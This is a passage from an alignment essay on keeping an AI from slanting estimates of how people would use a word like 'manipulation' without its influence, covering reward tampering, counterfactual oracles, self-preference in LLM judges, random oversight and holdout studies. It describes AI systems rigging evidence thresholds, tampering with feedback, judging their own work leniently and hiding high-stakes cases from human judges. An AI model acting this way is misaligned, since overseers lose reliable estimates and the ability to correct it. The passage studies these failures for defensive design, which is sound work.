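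The counterfactual agent avoids all these mistakes, but the comparison favours it. The mother's answer is correct here only because Armstrong and colleagues chose the counterfactual rule as the standard. Each agent also starts with accurate beliefs about how the parents are likely to answer.

### Counterfactual reward modelling

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse the same idea with causal graphs in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program that computes the reward initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the program, but the agent can also change the program's settings itself. An ordinary agent sets the rewards for both rocks and diamonds to plus one and collects everything.

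*Counterfactual reward modelling* removes the benefit of changing the settings. The graph contains two copies of most variables, one for what actually happens and one for what would have happened under a safe default policy. The agent's score depends on where the rocks and diamonds actually are and on what the reward program would have been under the default policy. If the default policy is to go to the user and stay there, that program rewards diamonds, so the agent collects diamonds.

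Everitt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, such an agent has only one possible reason to influence its actual reward program, which is to make that program more informative about the counterfactual one. One assumption is that the program is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. People's use of the word "manipulation" is not private, because someone who calls a message manipulation is less likely to buy what it advertises and more likely to complain to a regulator. An AI rewarded for sales could therefore gain by weakening the word, even if its goal depended on how people would have used the word without the AI's influence.

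Seeking information can also cause harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn the user's preferences. The AI may also ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose journalists expose how the AI's messages exploit bereaved people, and the public starts calling those messages manipulation. Without the AI, there would have been nothing to expose, so the AI might disregard the change in usage.

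Everitt and colleagues compare counterfactual reward modelling with *direct learning*, in which the agent treats what the user says as evidence about the user's real goal. Direct learning is very sensitive to the agent's prior and to its assumptions about how the user's words relate to that goal. Nobody observes the goal, so the agent can't learn those assumptions from data and the designer has to specify them. Counterfactual reward modelling can avoid this if the mechanism that produces the reward function is stable, learnable and the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

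The rocks and diamonds example assumes that the agent has explored the grid and learnt how the user makes corrections. An agent can visit a simulated user thousands of times, but it can't observe how people use English over the same three years both with and without its influence.

### What an uninfluenceable rule takes for granted

Armstrong and colleagues state that their agent is "assumed to know the causal graph and the relevant probabilities". This assumption removes most of the difficulty of estimating counterfactual usage.

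The child's rule was the same in all three rows of the table, and only the probabilities of the parents' answers differed. So whether a rule counts as uninfluenceable depends on the prior. A child who wrongly believes that the parents always agree will ask whichever is nearer and think it is finding out a fact. If the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the child's career, although the child never tried to rig anything. Likewise, an AI that wrongly believes it has had no effect on its users' language might survey them because they are easy to reach, find that 32% call the message manipulation, and send it in good faith.

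A wrong prior also causes errors when the AI surveys everyone. Its goal is then uninfluenceable, because nothing it does now can change what people would have said. But if it starts out favouring the drift model when the AI model is true, it will still probably conclude that the share is 40%. Making the rule uninfluenceable removes the incentive to change the answer but doesn't make the AI's estimate of it more accurate.

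People could correct the AI if they noticed the mistake, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning rule people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the AI could try to influence the modifications. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise: the AI plans as if its learning rule will never change. It then has no reason to resist or cause a change, and people can replace the rule if it causes problems. I think something like this is necessary, because otherwise a designer who chose a bad prior would be stuck with it.

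### Whether a reasoner can choose convenient beliefs

A critic may object that an AI that reasons correctly can't steer the estimate in its own favour, because a Bayesian's beliefs depend on its prior and its evidence, not on what it would like to be true.

Fooling itself wouldn't seem worthwhile to such an agent. Suppose it gets 1 point for sending a message that people would have accepted and loses 3 for sending one they would have called manipulation. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that people would have accepted the message, sending it has an expected value of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. If it could raise its belief to 80%, it would send the message and expect to gain 0.2. But it has to decide whether to change its belief while it still holds the old one, and so it expects that the change would lead it to send the message and lose 2.2.

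This is a good objection to the idea that an AI knowingly talks itself into a false belief, but it doesn't explain where the AI got its prior, which for a trained system comes partly from training. Suppose developers train a mixture of two variants, one that assumes the word drifted naturally and one that assumes the AI changed it. Both predict every recorded survey equally well, so accuracy tests can't tell them apart. But the natural-drift variant permits more messages. If the developers reward messages sent, and each round of training makes that variant 10% more common relative to the other, the odds in its favour rise from 1 to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, after 20 rounds. It then makes up 87% of the mixture, even though neither variant chose what to believe.

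Selection would instead favour a variant that forbids too much if the developers punished every complaint and did not reward messages sent. There is some evidence that training can shape how a model reasons. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that when models were later given rules that conflicted with their training objectives, they produced plausible justifications for breaking those rules.

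### Choosing which evidence to gather

Even an AI that is a perfect Bayesian with a sensible prior can influence the verdict by choosing what to investigate. Suppose the AI faces 100 kinds of message. People would have accepted 30 of them and called the other 70 manipulation, but the AI can't tell which are which. It is allowed to send any message that it is at least 60% sure people would have accepted.

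A perfect study would clear only the 30 acceptable messages. The AI could instead choose a looser study that clears those 30 and also 20 of the 70 others. Since 30 of the 50 cleared messages are acceptable, the AI can be 60% sure of each and may send all 50. It has followed Bayes' rule, and its average confidence across the 100 messages is 30% under either study, which matches the share that are acceptable. It can send 20 more messages with the looser study because permission to send depends only on whether its confidence reaches 60%.

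In the terms used by Armstrong and colleagues, the 60% standard makes the rule riggable, even though the AI cannot influence the fact it is investigating. The designer can avoid this by penalizing the AI for the mistakes it expects to make. If it gains 1 point for each acceptable message and loses 1.5 for each unacceptable one, it should still send a message only when it is at least 60% sure. By its own calculation, the perfect study is now worth 30 points and the loose study 30 − 20 × 1.5 = 0, so it would choose the perfect study. But this works only if the AI computes the expected penalty honestly, because nobody can check afterwards which messages people would have accepted.

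### Learning from its own words

An AI can also mislead itself without gaining anything. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes *self-delusion*, in which a model treats its own outputs as evidence about the world.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from an expert who always knows where the prize is and opens that box. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. In a new case, the model has to choose for itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, treats this choice like one of the expert's, and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, when the correct probability is still one half.

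The remedy is to treat the model's own choices as interventions:

P(prize in box 1 | expert chose box 1) = 1, but P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues also tried this on a simulated slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. They ran each version of the model three times, for twenty rounds each. The version that took its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two runs. The version that treated them as interventions was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of all three. Six runs can only illustrate the problem, but it follows from the probabilities. The expert is 6 times as likely to choose arm 3 if it is the best arm, and arm 3 is a third as likely to pay nothing if it is the best. If a model chooses arm 3 and loses, and counts both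 the choice and the loss as evidence, it multiplies its odds that arm 3 is the best by 6 × 1/3 = 2.

The same mistake can affect an estimate of how people use a word. Ortega and colleagues point out that if a language model's text enters the data from which it later learns, the data will confirm the model's biases. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 texts about tailored messages. People wrote 400 of them, and 70% of those call the messages manipulation. The AI wrote the other 600, and 10% of those do. If the AI treats all the texts as evidence of how people speak, it will estimate that people call the messages manipulation 34% of the time (280 + 60 out of 1,000). The more it writes, the closer that estimate comes to its own 10%.

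This mistake pulls the estimate towards whatever the AI has been saying, whether or not that serves the AI's interests. It favours the AI if the AI has been calling its messages friendly reminders, but would work against the AI if it had been warning people about them.

Labelling AI-written text would help, but some of the 400 texts written by people may repeat what those people read in the AI's 600. Ortega and colleagues stress that treating an output as an intervention requires knowing the causal structure, which the child, the grid agents and the diamond collector also needed to know. They add that self-delusion matters little when other observations clearly reveal the hidden fact, as opening the box reveals the prize. But no observation directly reveals what people would have said without the AI.

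### Evidence from language models that judge

Several recent experiments test whether language models judge fairly when they are connected to what they are judging. The closest to an AI assessing its own messages is in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). Ten models rated how safe or correct an action was, either in a fresh conversation or directly after taking the action.

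Models tended to rate the same action more favourably after taking it. In a test on code, a model that judged patches in a fresh conversation had a 99% chance of rating a working patch above a faulty one. This fell to 92% when it judged a patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did both in the same reply. In one setting, the bias made models five times as likely to approve code they had written after following malicious instructions hidden in a file. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself, so leaving that information out would not remove the bias.

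Other studies test whether models prefer their own work to that of others. A model can do so without being biased if its work is better or if it judges hard cases poorly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for how good each judge is. This reduced the measured self-preference by nearly 99% on average on one set of mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still significantly favoured their own answers on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models favour their own outputs because these seem familiar. Among the most familiar outputs, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions.

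An AI judge's verdicts can depend on their stated consequences as well as on who wrote the text. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe. They then repeated the test with a sentence added to the instructions, saying either that low scores would lead to the retraining or permanent shutdown of the model under evaluation, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges became more lenient or didn't change. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful responses that one judge called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. The researchers could examine the written reasoning of only one judge, and a keyword search of 4,560 of its judgments found no mention of the consequences.

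Gupta and colleagues report that 58 or more such results out of 72 would be very unlikely by chance. However, they counted comparisons with no change as lenient, and the 72 comparisons reuse the same responses and judges, so the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The largest shift came from the sentence about releasing the model to millions of users, which they had expected to make judges stricter. The judges may have been reacting to any mention of consequences rather than to what their verdicts would lead to.

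These experiments make it plausible that a language model would judge its own messages leniently, and that its written reasoning might not reveal this. They don't show that a model's estimates change with its rewards. Khullar and colleagues didn't reward the models for approving their own actions, and the consequences that Gupta and colleagues described affected another model. A more direct experiment would give copies of one model the same survey records, tell half of them that a low counterfactual share permits the message and the other half that a high share does, and compare their estimates.

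### QACI: asking a person in the past

The *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, is a proposal to base an AI's goal on an answer from before the AI existed. A person at a computer generates a large block of random data, called the question, and some time later saves a file, called the answer. Only then do the designers start the AI. Its goal depends on what the person would have saved if the block had contained a real question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The random data only mark a unique place in history where the AI can hypothetically substitute a different text.

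Like the envelope from an hour ago, this protects the answer from the AI, because nothing the AI does now can change what the person would have written then. It is also more flexible than an old survey, because the imagined question can describe something the person had never heard of. Designers could use it to ask whether a new kind of personalised message is manipulation. The reply would be one person's judgement, not the share of a population who hold that view, and other AI systems might already have influenced that person. Whoever described the message could also influence the reply, so the AI should not write the description.

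In the formal version by Leake and Persson, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Consider all the universes that a certain kind of computer program could produce, with weights that favour simple ones.
2. In each universe, look for the question with a pair of programs, one that extracts the block of data and one that puts another block in its place. Simple and fast programs get more weight.
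3. Insert the new question and follow the universe forward.
4. Look for an answer that carries a signature computed from the answer and the new question.
5. Read the answer as a mathematical formula that scores the AI's possible actions, and combine the scores from all the universes.

The prior is part of the goal's definition here, so the AI can't replace it with a more convenient one. This is better than letting the AI use its own prior, although the designers could still choose a bad one. Leake and Persson worry that the search could find the wrong thing. For example, an attacker could take control of the answer by creating copies of the question elsewhere, so their formula gives priority to the matches closest in time. They also discuss the possibility that the AI is inside a simulation that someone else controls, but have no clear solution to it.

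The full calculation is far too large to carry out, so the AI has to estimate the result by guessing what the person would have written, using whatever it can learn about them. If the person called one tailored advertisement manipulative and another helpful in old emails, those emails may be consistent with either verdict on the AI's new message. Whether the AI sends the message would then depend on its own assumptions about the person, which may be too permissive if its training rewarded sending messages.

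## Withholding the AI's influence at random

An estimate of counterfactual usage can stay wrong for years without anyone noticing, because people normally can't observe that usage. Researchers can observe some of it by keeping a *holdout*, a small, randomly chosen set of people or occasions from which they withhold the AI's influence. If the AI has to commit to its estimate beforehand, they can then score it against how people in the holdout use the word.

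Even a small holdout can correct a bad prior. The counterfactual share was 40% under the drift model and 70% under the AI model, and no record of exposed speakers could distinguish between the two models. Suppose researchers ask 20 speakers from a sound holdout, and 14 apply the word. Each "yes" is 1.75 times as likely under the AI model as under the drift model, and each "no" is half as likely, so the full set of answers is 1.75¹⁴ × 0.5⁶, or about 39, times as likely under the AI model. Someone who initially gave natural drift a probability of 80% would now give it about 9%.

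### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

In AI alignment, an *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. Its answers can still change what happens. If it predicts that a company will do well, for example, investors may make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which gains nothing by this:

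1. People ask about something that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives an answer, which nobody has read yet.
3. With a small probability, a random event erases the answer.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

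The oracle can be rewarded only for erased answers, and an erased answer can't affect the outcome. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, as in counterfactual reward modelling.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on occasions when its prediction was erased before anyone read it, but not on the others, because it kept predicting the profit without its influence. If it had been rewarded on the occasions when people read the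 prediction, it could have been exactly right about this company by predicting 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5) instead of the 6 that a counterfactual goal needs.

If an AI answers 10,000 questions about usage and a random 1% of the answers are erased, researchers get about 100 scored cases. In each case, people go without an answer they wanted, and someone still has to find out the truth. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. They also warn against putting the erased question to a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The same problem arises when people whose answers were erased turn to a rival chatbot.

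Erasing an answer also removes only that answer's influence. An AI that has talked to the public for three years has already affected the people whose reaction it is predicting, so researchers would have to score its predictions against the reactions of people it has never reached.

In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the model that the AI uses for planning. People still get every answer, but there are no real erasures to check the AI's predictions against.

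### Why an honest estimate scores best

A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting the value they really expect. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the general form

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o),

where F is the outcome, o is the answer, g is any smooth function that curves upwards, and g′ is its slope. If g(o) is o², the score is F² − (F − o)². The oracle can't affect F on an erased occasion, so it does best by making the squared error as small as it can.

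Suppose the AI expects 70% of held-out people to call the message manipulation. Researchers pick one of them at random, and F is 1 if she applies the word and 0 if she doesn't. Leaving out the F² term, the expected scores for two possible reports are:

- 70%: −(0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = −0.210
- 49%: −(0.7 × 0.51² + 0.3 × 0.49²) = −0.254

Reporting honestly gains the AI 0.044 points. Some reasonable-looking scores don't reward honesty. If the AI lost the size of its error instead of the square, it would do best by reporting 100%, with an expected loss of 0.30 compared with 0.42 for reporting its honest estimate of 70%.

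The rule works only if the AI gains nothing else from its estimate. An estimate of 49% lets it send the message. If sending is worth 1 point and only 1% of estimates are scored, the researchers would have to multiply the score by more than 2,200 to make honesty the better choice. If the AI expected 51%, they would have to multiply it by about 250,000, because lowering an estimate by two points reduces the score so little. It is safer for a system that earns nothing from the messages to make the estimate, and the zero reward for unerased answers ensures this.

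### Judging a random fraction of cases

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* presents a related design by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Whenever a system needs approval for an action, it flips a coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time. If the coin comes up heads, the system gives a person the relevant context and asks for a judgement, which may take hours and arrive long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction.

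At that rate, 10 million decisions produce 100 judgements, so one person could oversee many machines. Christiano thinks a sophisticated AI might manage without real consultations, by predicting what someone would have said if trained for the job. But real consultations give the AI a definite event to predict and data to learn from.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* compares counterfactual oversight with the usual practice of labelling training examples before deployment. In counterfactual oversight, people label a random sample of real cases after the system has made its decisions. As long as the system can't predict which cases they will label, it can't behave well only on those. The results are still subject to sampling error. If 3% of all decisions are wrong, 100 random checks will find no errors about 5% of the time.

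Counterfactual oversight removes less of the AI's influence than its name suggests. The person consulted lives among the AI's users and may be one of them. If the AI has weakened the meaning of "manipulation" for everybody, this person will use the weakened meaning, and the AI will get a perfect score for predicting their judgment. To estimate counterfactual usage, the designers would have to choose judges whom the AI had not influenced. Christiano allows a group to take the person's place, so a panel of held-out speakers could be the judges.

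### MusicLab's uninfluenced group

MusicLab, the online music experiment that Sinha and colleagues used to test their correction, included an uninfluenced group by design. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the experiment, in which 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Most participants came from a website popular with American teenagers and young adults.

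A random 20% of visitors, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", each with 10% of the visitors, and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. Each of the two experiments had about 1,400 people in the independent group and 700 in each world. In one experiment the songs appeared in random order, and in the other, visitors to the eight worlds saw them ranked by downloads.

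Downloads were more unequal in every one of the eight worlds than in the independent group, and ranking the songs increased the inequality. Success was also less predictable. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

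Someone who saw only one world couldn't have told which hits owed their success to the download counts. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, shows how misleading the record of a single world can be. The researchers inverted the song popularity that participants saw, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

People without the AI would still learn words from each other, so a holdout for language can't isolate them the way MusicLab isolated its independent group, whose visitors had no information about each other's choices. Researchers need whole communities that go without the AI but whose members still talk to each other.

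The eight worlds also suggest that such communities could come to differ even if they started out the same. Suppose six in ten AI-free communities would have ended up with 70% of people calling the message manipulation, and the other four with 30%. The average is 54%, which is enough to forbid the message, but none of the communities would have ended up near that figure. The designer would have to say whether the goal follows the average or something else, and researchers couldn't estimate either from a single community.

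### How many people to hold out

Suppose that 45% of exposed people apply the word, compared with 55% of held-out people. To detect a difference between shares p and q, the standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Here n is 7.84 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 390 people per group. The formula from Gower-Winter and Krempl would give 192, which would reduce the power to only about 50%.

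The rule about the message depends on whether the share among held-out people reaches 50%, not on how it compares with the share among exposed people. Distinguishing 55% from 50% with the same error rates requires about 780 held-out people.

Both figures assume that researchers assign people one by one. If they assign whole communities, they need more people, because neighbours tend to speak alike and 50 of them provide less information than 50 strangers. The *within-community correlation* is the share of the variation in people's answers that lies between communities. If it is 0.05 and researchers survey 50 people in each community, the sample has to grow by a factor of

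1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45.

Comparing 45% with 55% then takes about 1,350 people in 27 communities per group, and comparing 55% with the threshold takes about 2,700 held-out people in 54 communities. Surveying more people in each community reduces the number of communities needed, but comparing 45% with 55% still takes at least 20 per group (390 × 0.05), even if researchers survey everyone in them. For a word whose use varies a lot from place to place, the correlation could be much higher. If it were 0.2, the same comparison would take 85 communities per group, with 50 people surveyed in each.

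### How long companies withhold AI tools

Companies already run much larger holdouts than this, but they are usually short. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Alibaba withheld an AI assistant from a random 3,045 of 5,940 new customer service agents for four weeks in early 2024, then gave it to all its agents the next day. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes an experiment, begun in October 2024, in which the Washington Post withheld AI answers in its search feature from 26,639 of 37,561 readers before launching them. The controlled trials of chatbots reviewed in *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lasted three or four weeks, and people drop out of longer ones, according to the review.

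The closest case to the manipulation example is an AI system that writes personalised marketing messages. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026) describes a test on about 8.8 million users, with a lasting holdout of 10% (about 880,000 people) who received the platform's ordinary messages. The test mainly measured how many days people were active in the app. Asking 780 of the people held out whether they would call a personalised marketing message manipulation would have cost little. Their answers would show the effect of withholding only this system, though, because they could still use other AI.

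The effects measured in a short test can differ from the long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, who said experiments on online platforms usually last between three days and three months. Most of them thought effects seldom change direction later. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But when Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after one month and lower after two years.

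Those examples concern product features, and there is less reason to expect a language to respond within weeks. If an AI steadily lowered the share of people who call the message manipulation from 70% to 40% over three years, the share would fall by 0.8 points in the first month. Detecting that would take about 48,000 people per group, even without allowing for communities. The researchers would then have to assume that the next 35 months resembled the first.

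A three-year holdout would avoid this assumption, but the AI would change during it, so the experiment would measure the effect of a series of versions. Sigerson and colleagues list such evolving treatments as an open problem. The problem matters less for counterfactual usage, which is meant to exclude the influence of every version.

People may also refuse to be held out. In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, paid 57 software developers to work on their own tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. Many other developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these refusals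 more common. A holdout of volunteers could miss the people who rely on AI most, whose language it may have changed most.

### Stopping is different from never starting

Once nearly everyone uses an AI, researchers can still take it away from a random few people, but this measures the effect of giving it up. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 ChatGPT users go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than thirty of them. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. Two weeks after participants were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 of the 625 answered that survey. The effect was larger for people with older accounts.

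The 14-day group still reported using AI less, which may partly explain why the difference lasted. The results also concern loneliness rather than language. But they show that the effect of withdrawal can depend on how long someone has used an AI, so it need not be the opposite of the effect of starting.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to word use. Thirty-one students did creative tasks with ChatGPT for five days, while 30 others worked alone. When the ChatGPT group later worked without it, they did no better overall than the others, but their answers were still unusually alike. On a measure of how similar the texts in a group were, the two groups started at 0.35 and 0.36. A month after the experiment, the former ChatGPT users scored 0.39 and the others 0.33. The study is small, but if the effect of five days' use can last a month, two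 weeks without AI may not be enough to remove the effect of three years' use.

This is also a reason against testing each person with and without the AI in turn, as one can with aspirin. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers this design, called a *crossover* trial, among others.

A sound holdout therefore has to start before exposure, so for an AI already in wide use, it can only cover new topics. When a company invents a new kind of message, its AI could avoid discussing it with a random set of users from the first day. Comparing their answers about whether the message is manipulative with everyone else's would show the effect of the AI's remarks about it. The comparison wouldn't show how people would have judged the message if the AI had never changed their criteria for manipulation, because both groups would already have the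 changed criteria.

### Cases that chance never picks

Random checks work best for common cases. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 questions concern messages to people in a suicidal crisis. If each question has a 1% chance of erasure, the probability that none of the 20 is scored is 82%. With Christiano's 0.001%, it is 99.98%.

Designers can select high-stakes cases with a higher probability and give each one less weight when they calculate averages. This is fairly easy in Christiano's design, where the system acts on its prediction anyway and a judgement takes only the judge's time. Under the counterfactual oracle, if the chance of erasure were 50%, people would lose half the answers in their most urgent cases. In both designs, someone has to recognise a high-stakes case in advance. If the AI does this, it can keep a case away from the judges by classing it as routine.

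### Keeping the held-out people uninfluenced

Held-out people talk to exposed people. In the example where 70% would apply the word without the AI and 40% apply it with it, let s be the fraction of the AI's effect that spreads to the holdout. The survey of held-out people then gives

70% − 30 points × s.

The message wrongly becomes permissible once s exceeds two thirds. If the true counterfactual share were 55%, this would happen once s exceeded one third. Whenever the AI has weakened a word, such leaks shift the estimate in the AI's favour. They also give an AI that benefits from a low estimate a reason to encourage its users to spread its vocabulary.

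To deal with leaks in MusicLab, Salganik and colleagues excluded data from visitors who said a friend had told them about a particular song or band, along with anything people did after logging off or after two hours. They couldn't rule out that some leaks remained, but argued that these would have made the differences between worlds look too small. Leaks were easier to deal with in MusicLab than they would be in a study of language, because hardly anyone outside the experiment was talking about those songs.

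Researchers usually respond by assigning the AI to whole communities, so that most of the people a held-out speaker talks to are also held out. This reduces leaks between neighbours but assumes that little of the AI's influence arrives from further away. A town without the AI still gets national newspapers, films and social media posts that people elsewhere wrote with its help. Researchers could compare word use across towns with different amounts of outside contact, but they would have to extrapolate to estimate how people in a town with no contact would use words.

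A *staggered release* makes community assignment easier to accept, because every community gets the AI eventually and chance decides only the order. Suppose a company releases its AI in four equal waves, a year apart. Just before the last wave, researchers can compare the first wave's communities, which have had the AI for three years, with the last wave's, which have never had it. By the earlier calculation, each of those two waves needs 27 communities, so the whole release needs 108.

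That comparison assumes that the waiting communities don't change how they speak because they expect the AI. Combining it with comparisons from earlier waves also requires an assumption about whether a year of exposure has the same effect whenever it begins. It might not, since the AI and the public debate about it will have changed. After the last wave, every community has the AI, so researchers will know how usage drifted without it only up to that date and will have to project how it would have drifted afterwards.

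## Constraints when no uninfluenced group is left

Once every community has the AI, researchers can no longer score its estimates against people it hasn't reached. They can still make it harder for the AI to produce self-serving estimates, and can sometimes detect them.

### Estimates fixed before deployment

A company can publish its estimate before it releases the AI. Suppose it announces that 70% of people now call the personalised message manipulation, and that it expects 66% to do so in three years without the AI. The AI cannot change these figures after its release, and nobody can choose a method after seeing which one would allow the message. In the invented example, different assumptions gave 40%, 58%, 64% and 70%. An estimator who could choose among them later could allow the message by finding an argument for the assumptions that gave 40%.

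Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Many scientists still prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, which makes it easy to argue for the drift model, the simplest one because it gives the AI no effect. Manski calls it "conflating science and advocacy" when researchers choose assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion.

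Publishing a forecast early doesn't remove a slant already in it, since a company that knows what the rule will be can forecast steep natural drift, say to 45%. An honest forecast can also go out of date, as a 2019 forecast for the word "mask" would have. The company could instead commit to a method, such as moving the 70% by the average change in twenty named comparison words. The estimate would then follow real drift, but the AI would gain if those words weakened too.

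*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes a similar requirement in a research programme called Scientist AI. If several of a predictor's answers are acceptable, whoever selects one must follow criteria written down in advance and open to audit. An auditor can check whether the company followed its criteria, but the criteria may still be bad. For an AI already in wide use, a company can set criteria in advance only for new versions and new kinds of message.

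### Tests with a known answer

In a *placebo-date* test, researchers pretend that the AI came out earlier than it did, as Yakura and colleagues did with ChatGPT. An estimator that finds an effect in years when the AI didn't exist is unreliable. But an estimator can pass this test and still make the self-serving error in the manipulation example, which is to blame natural drift for a change that the AI caused. One that always reports "no effect" would pass every placebo test. Researchers therefore also need to check that the estimator can detect effects they have planted. They could take old survey records, lower the answers of a made-up exposed group by 20 points, and see whether the estimator reports that fall.

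A *negative control* is an outcome that the AI could not have affected. Suppose the AI claims that people stopped calling tailored messages manipulation because they got used to modern selling. Then they should also have become less likely to call such messages "pushy", a word the AI has never discussed. If the share who call them pushy stayed at 68% while the share who call them manipulation fell from 70% to 40%, the AI's explanation becomes harder to believe. It could still be true, because something other than the AI might have changed how people use only one of the words. And if the AI's talk of friendly reminders had lowered both shares, the comparison would wrongly support the AI's explanation.

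Researchers can also compare the AI's errors on words where it has a stake with its errors on words where it has none. They could give it surveys up to 2015, ask it to predict people's answers in 2018, and tell it which answers would widen its permissions. Suppose it makes these errors on 50 words of each kind:

| What the estimate would do | Average error |
|---|---|
| A low estimate would permit more | −6 points |
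| A high estimate would permit more | +4 points |
| It would change nothing | −1 point |

The errors lean about 5 points towards whatever benefits the AI, whereas a general tendency to predict too low would push all three figures the same way. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 10-point gap between the first two rows is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the AI puts the counterfactual share for "manipulation" at 46%, correcting for its usual error of −6 points gives 52%, and the message is forbidden.

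An AI could pass this test because it had read the 2018 results in training, or because it recognised the test and behaved better than usual. A more basic limitation is that chatbots had no influence on language in 2018, so the test measures whether the AI misjudges natural drift in its own favour, but not whether it underestimates its own influence.

### Estimators with opposing interests

A regulator could ask a consumer organisation to make a rival estimate from the same records. If the company reports 42% and the organisation reports 66%, the regulator learns that the answer depends on the assumptions and can ask each side to defend its own. This exposes assumptions that only one side would make, but not errors they share, for example because both used language models trained on text that the AI had influenced.

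One option is to average the two figures, as climate scientists often do with the projections of several dozen modelling groups because they can't identify a best model. Manski points out that when researchers measure accuracy by squared error, an average prediction always does at least as well as the individual predictions do on average. If the true share is 70%, the company's estimate of 42% and the organisation's estimate of 66% have squared errors of 784 and 16, or 400 on average. Their average, 54%, has a squared error of 256, which is less than 400 but far more than the organisation's 16. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, since the company could get the message permitted by reporting 30% instead of 42%, which would bring the average down to 48%.

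Manski and two colleagues recommend keeping every credible climate model and choosing a policy that allows for each of them being right. For the message, that would mean treating both 42% and 66% as possible.

### Separating the system that estimates from the one that acts

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that could corrupt their own feedback. In a simulated 3D world, the feedback depended on the position of certain blocks, so an agent could raise its score by moving them.

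Under *decoupled approval*, the agent takes one action but receives feedback on another, drawn independently from the same policy. Suppose moving a block adds 10 points to the next feedback, whatever that feedback is about. In ordinary training, the agent learns that moving the block earned the 10 points. With decoupling, the points go to whichever action the agent asked about, so on average they give no action an advantage over the others.

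| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
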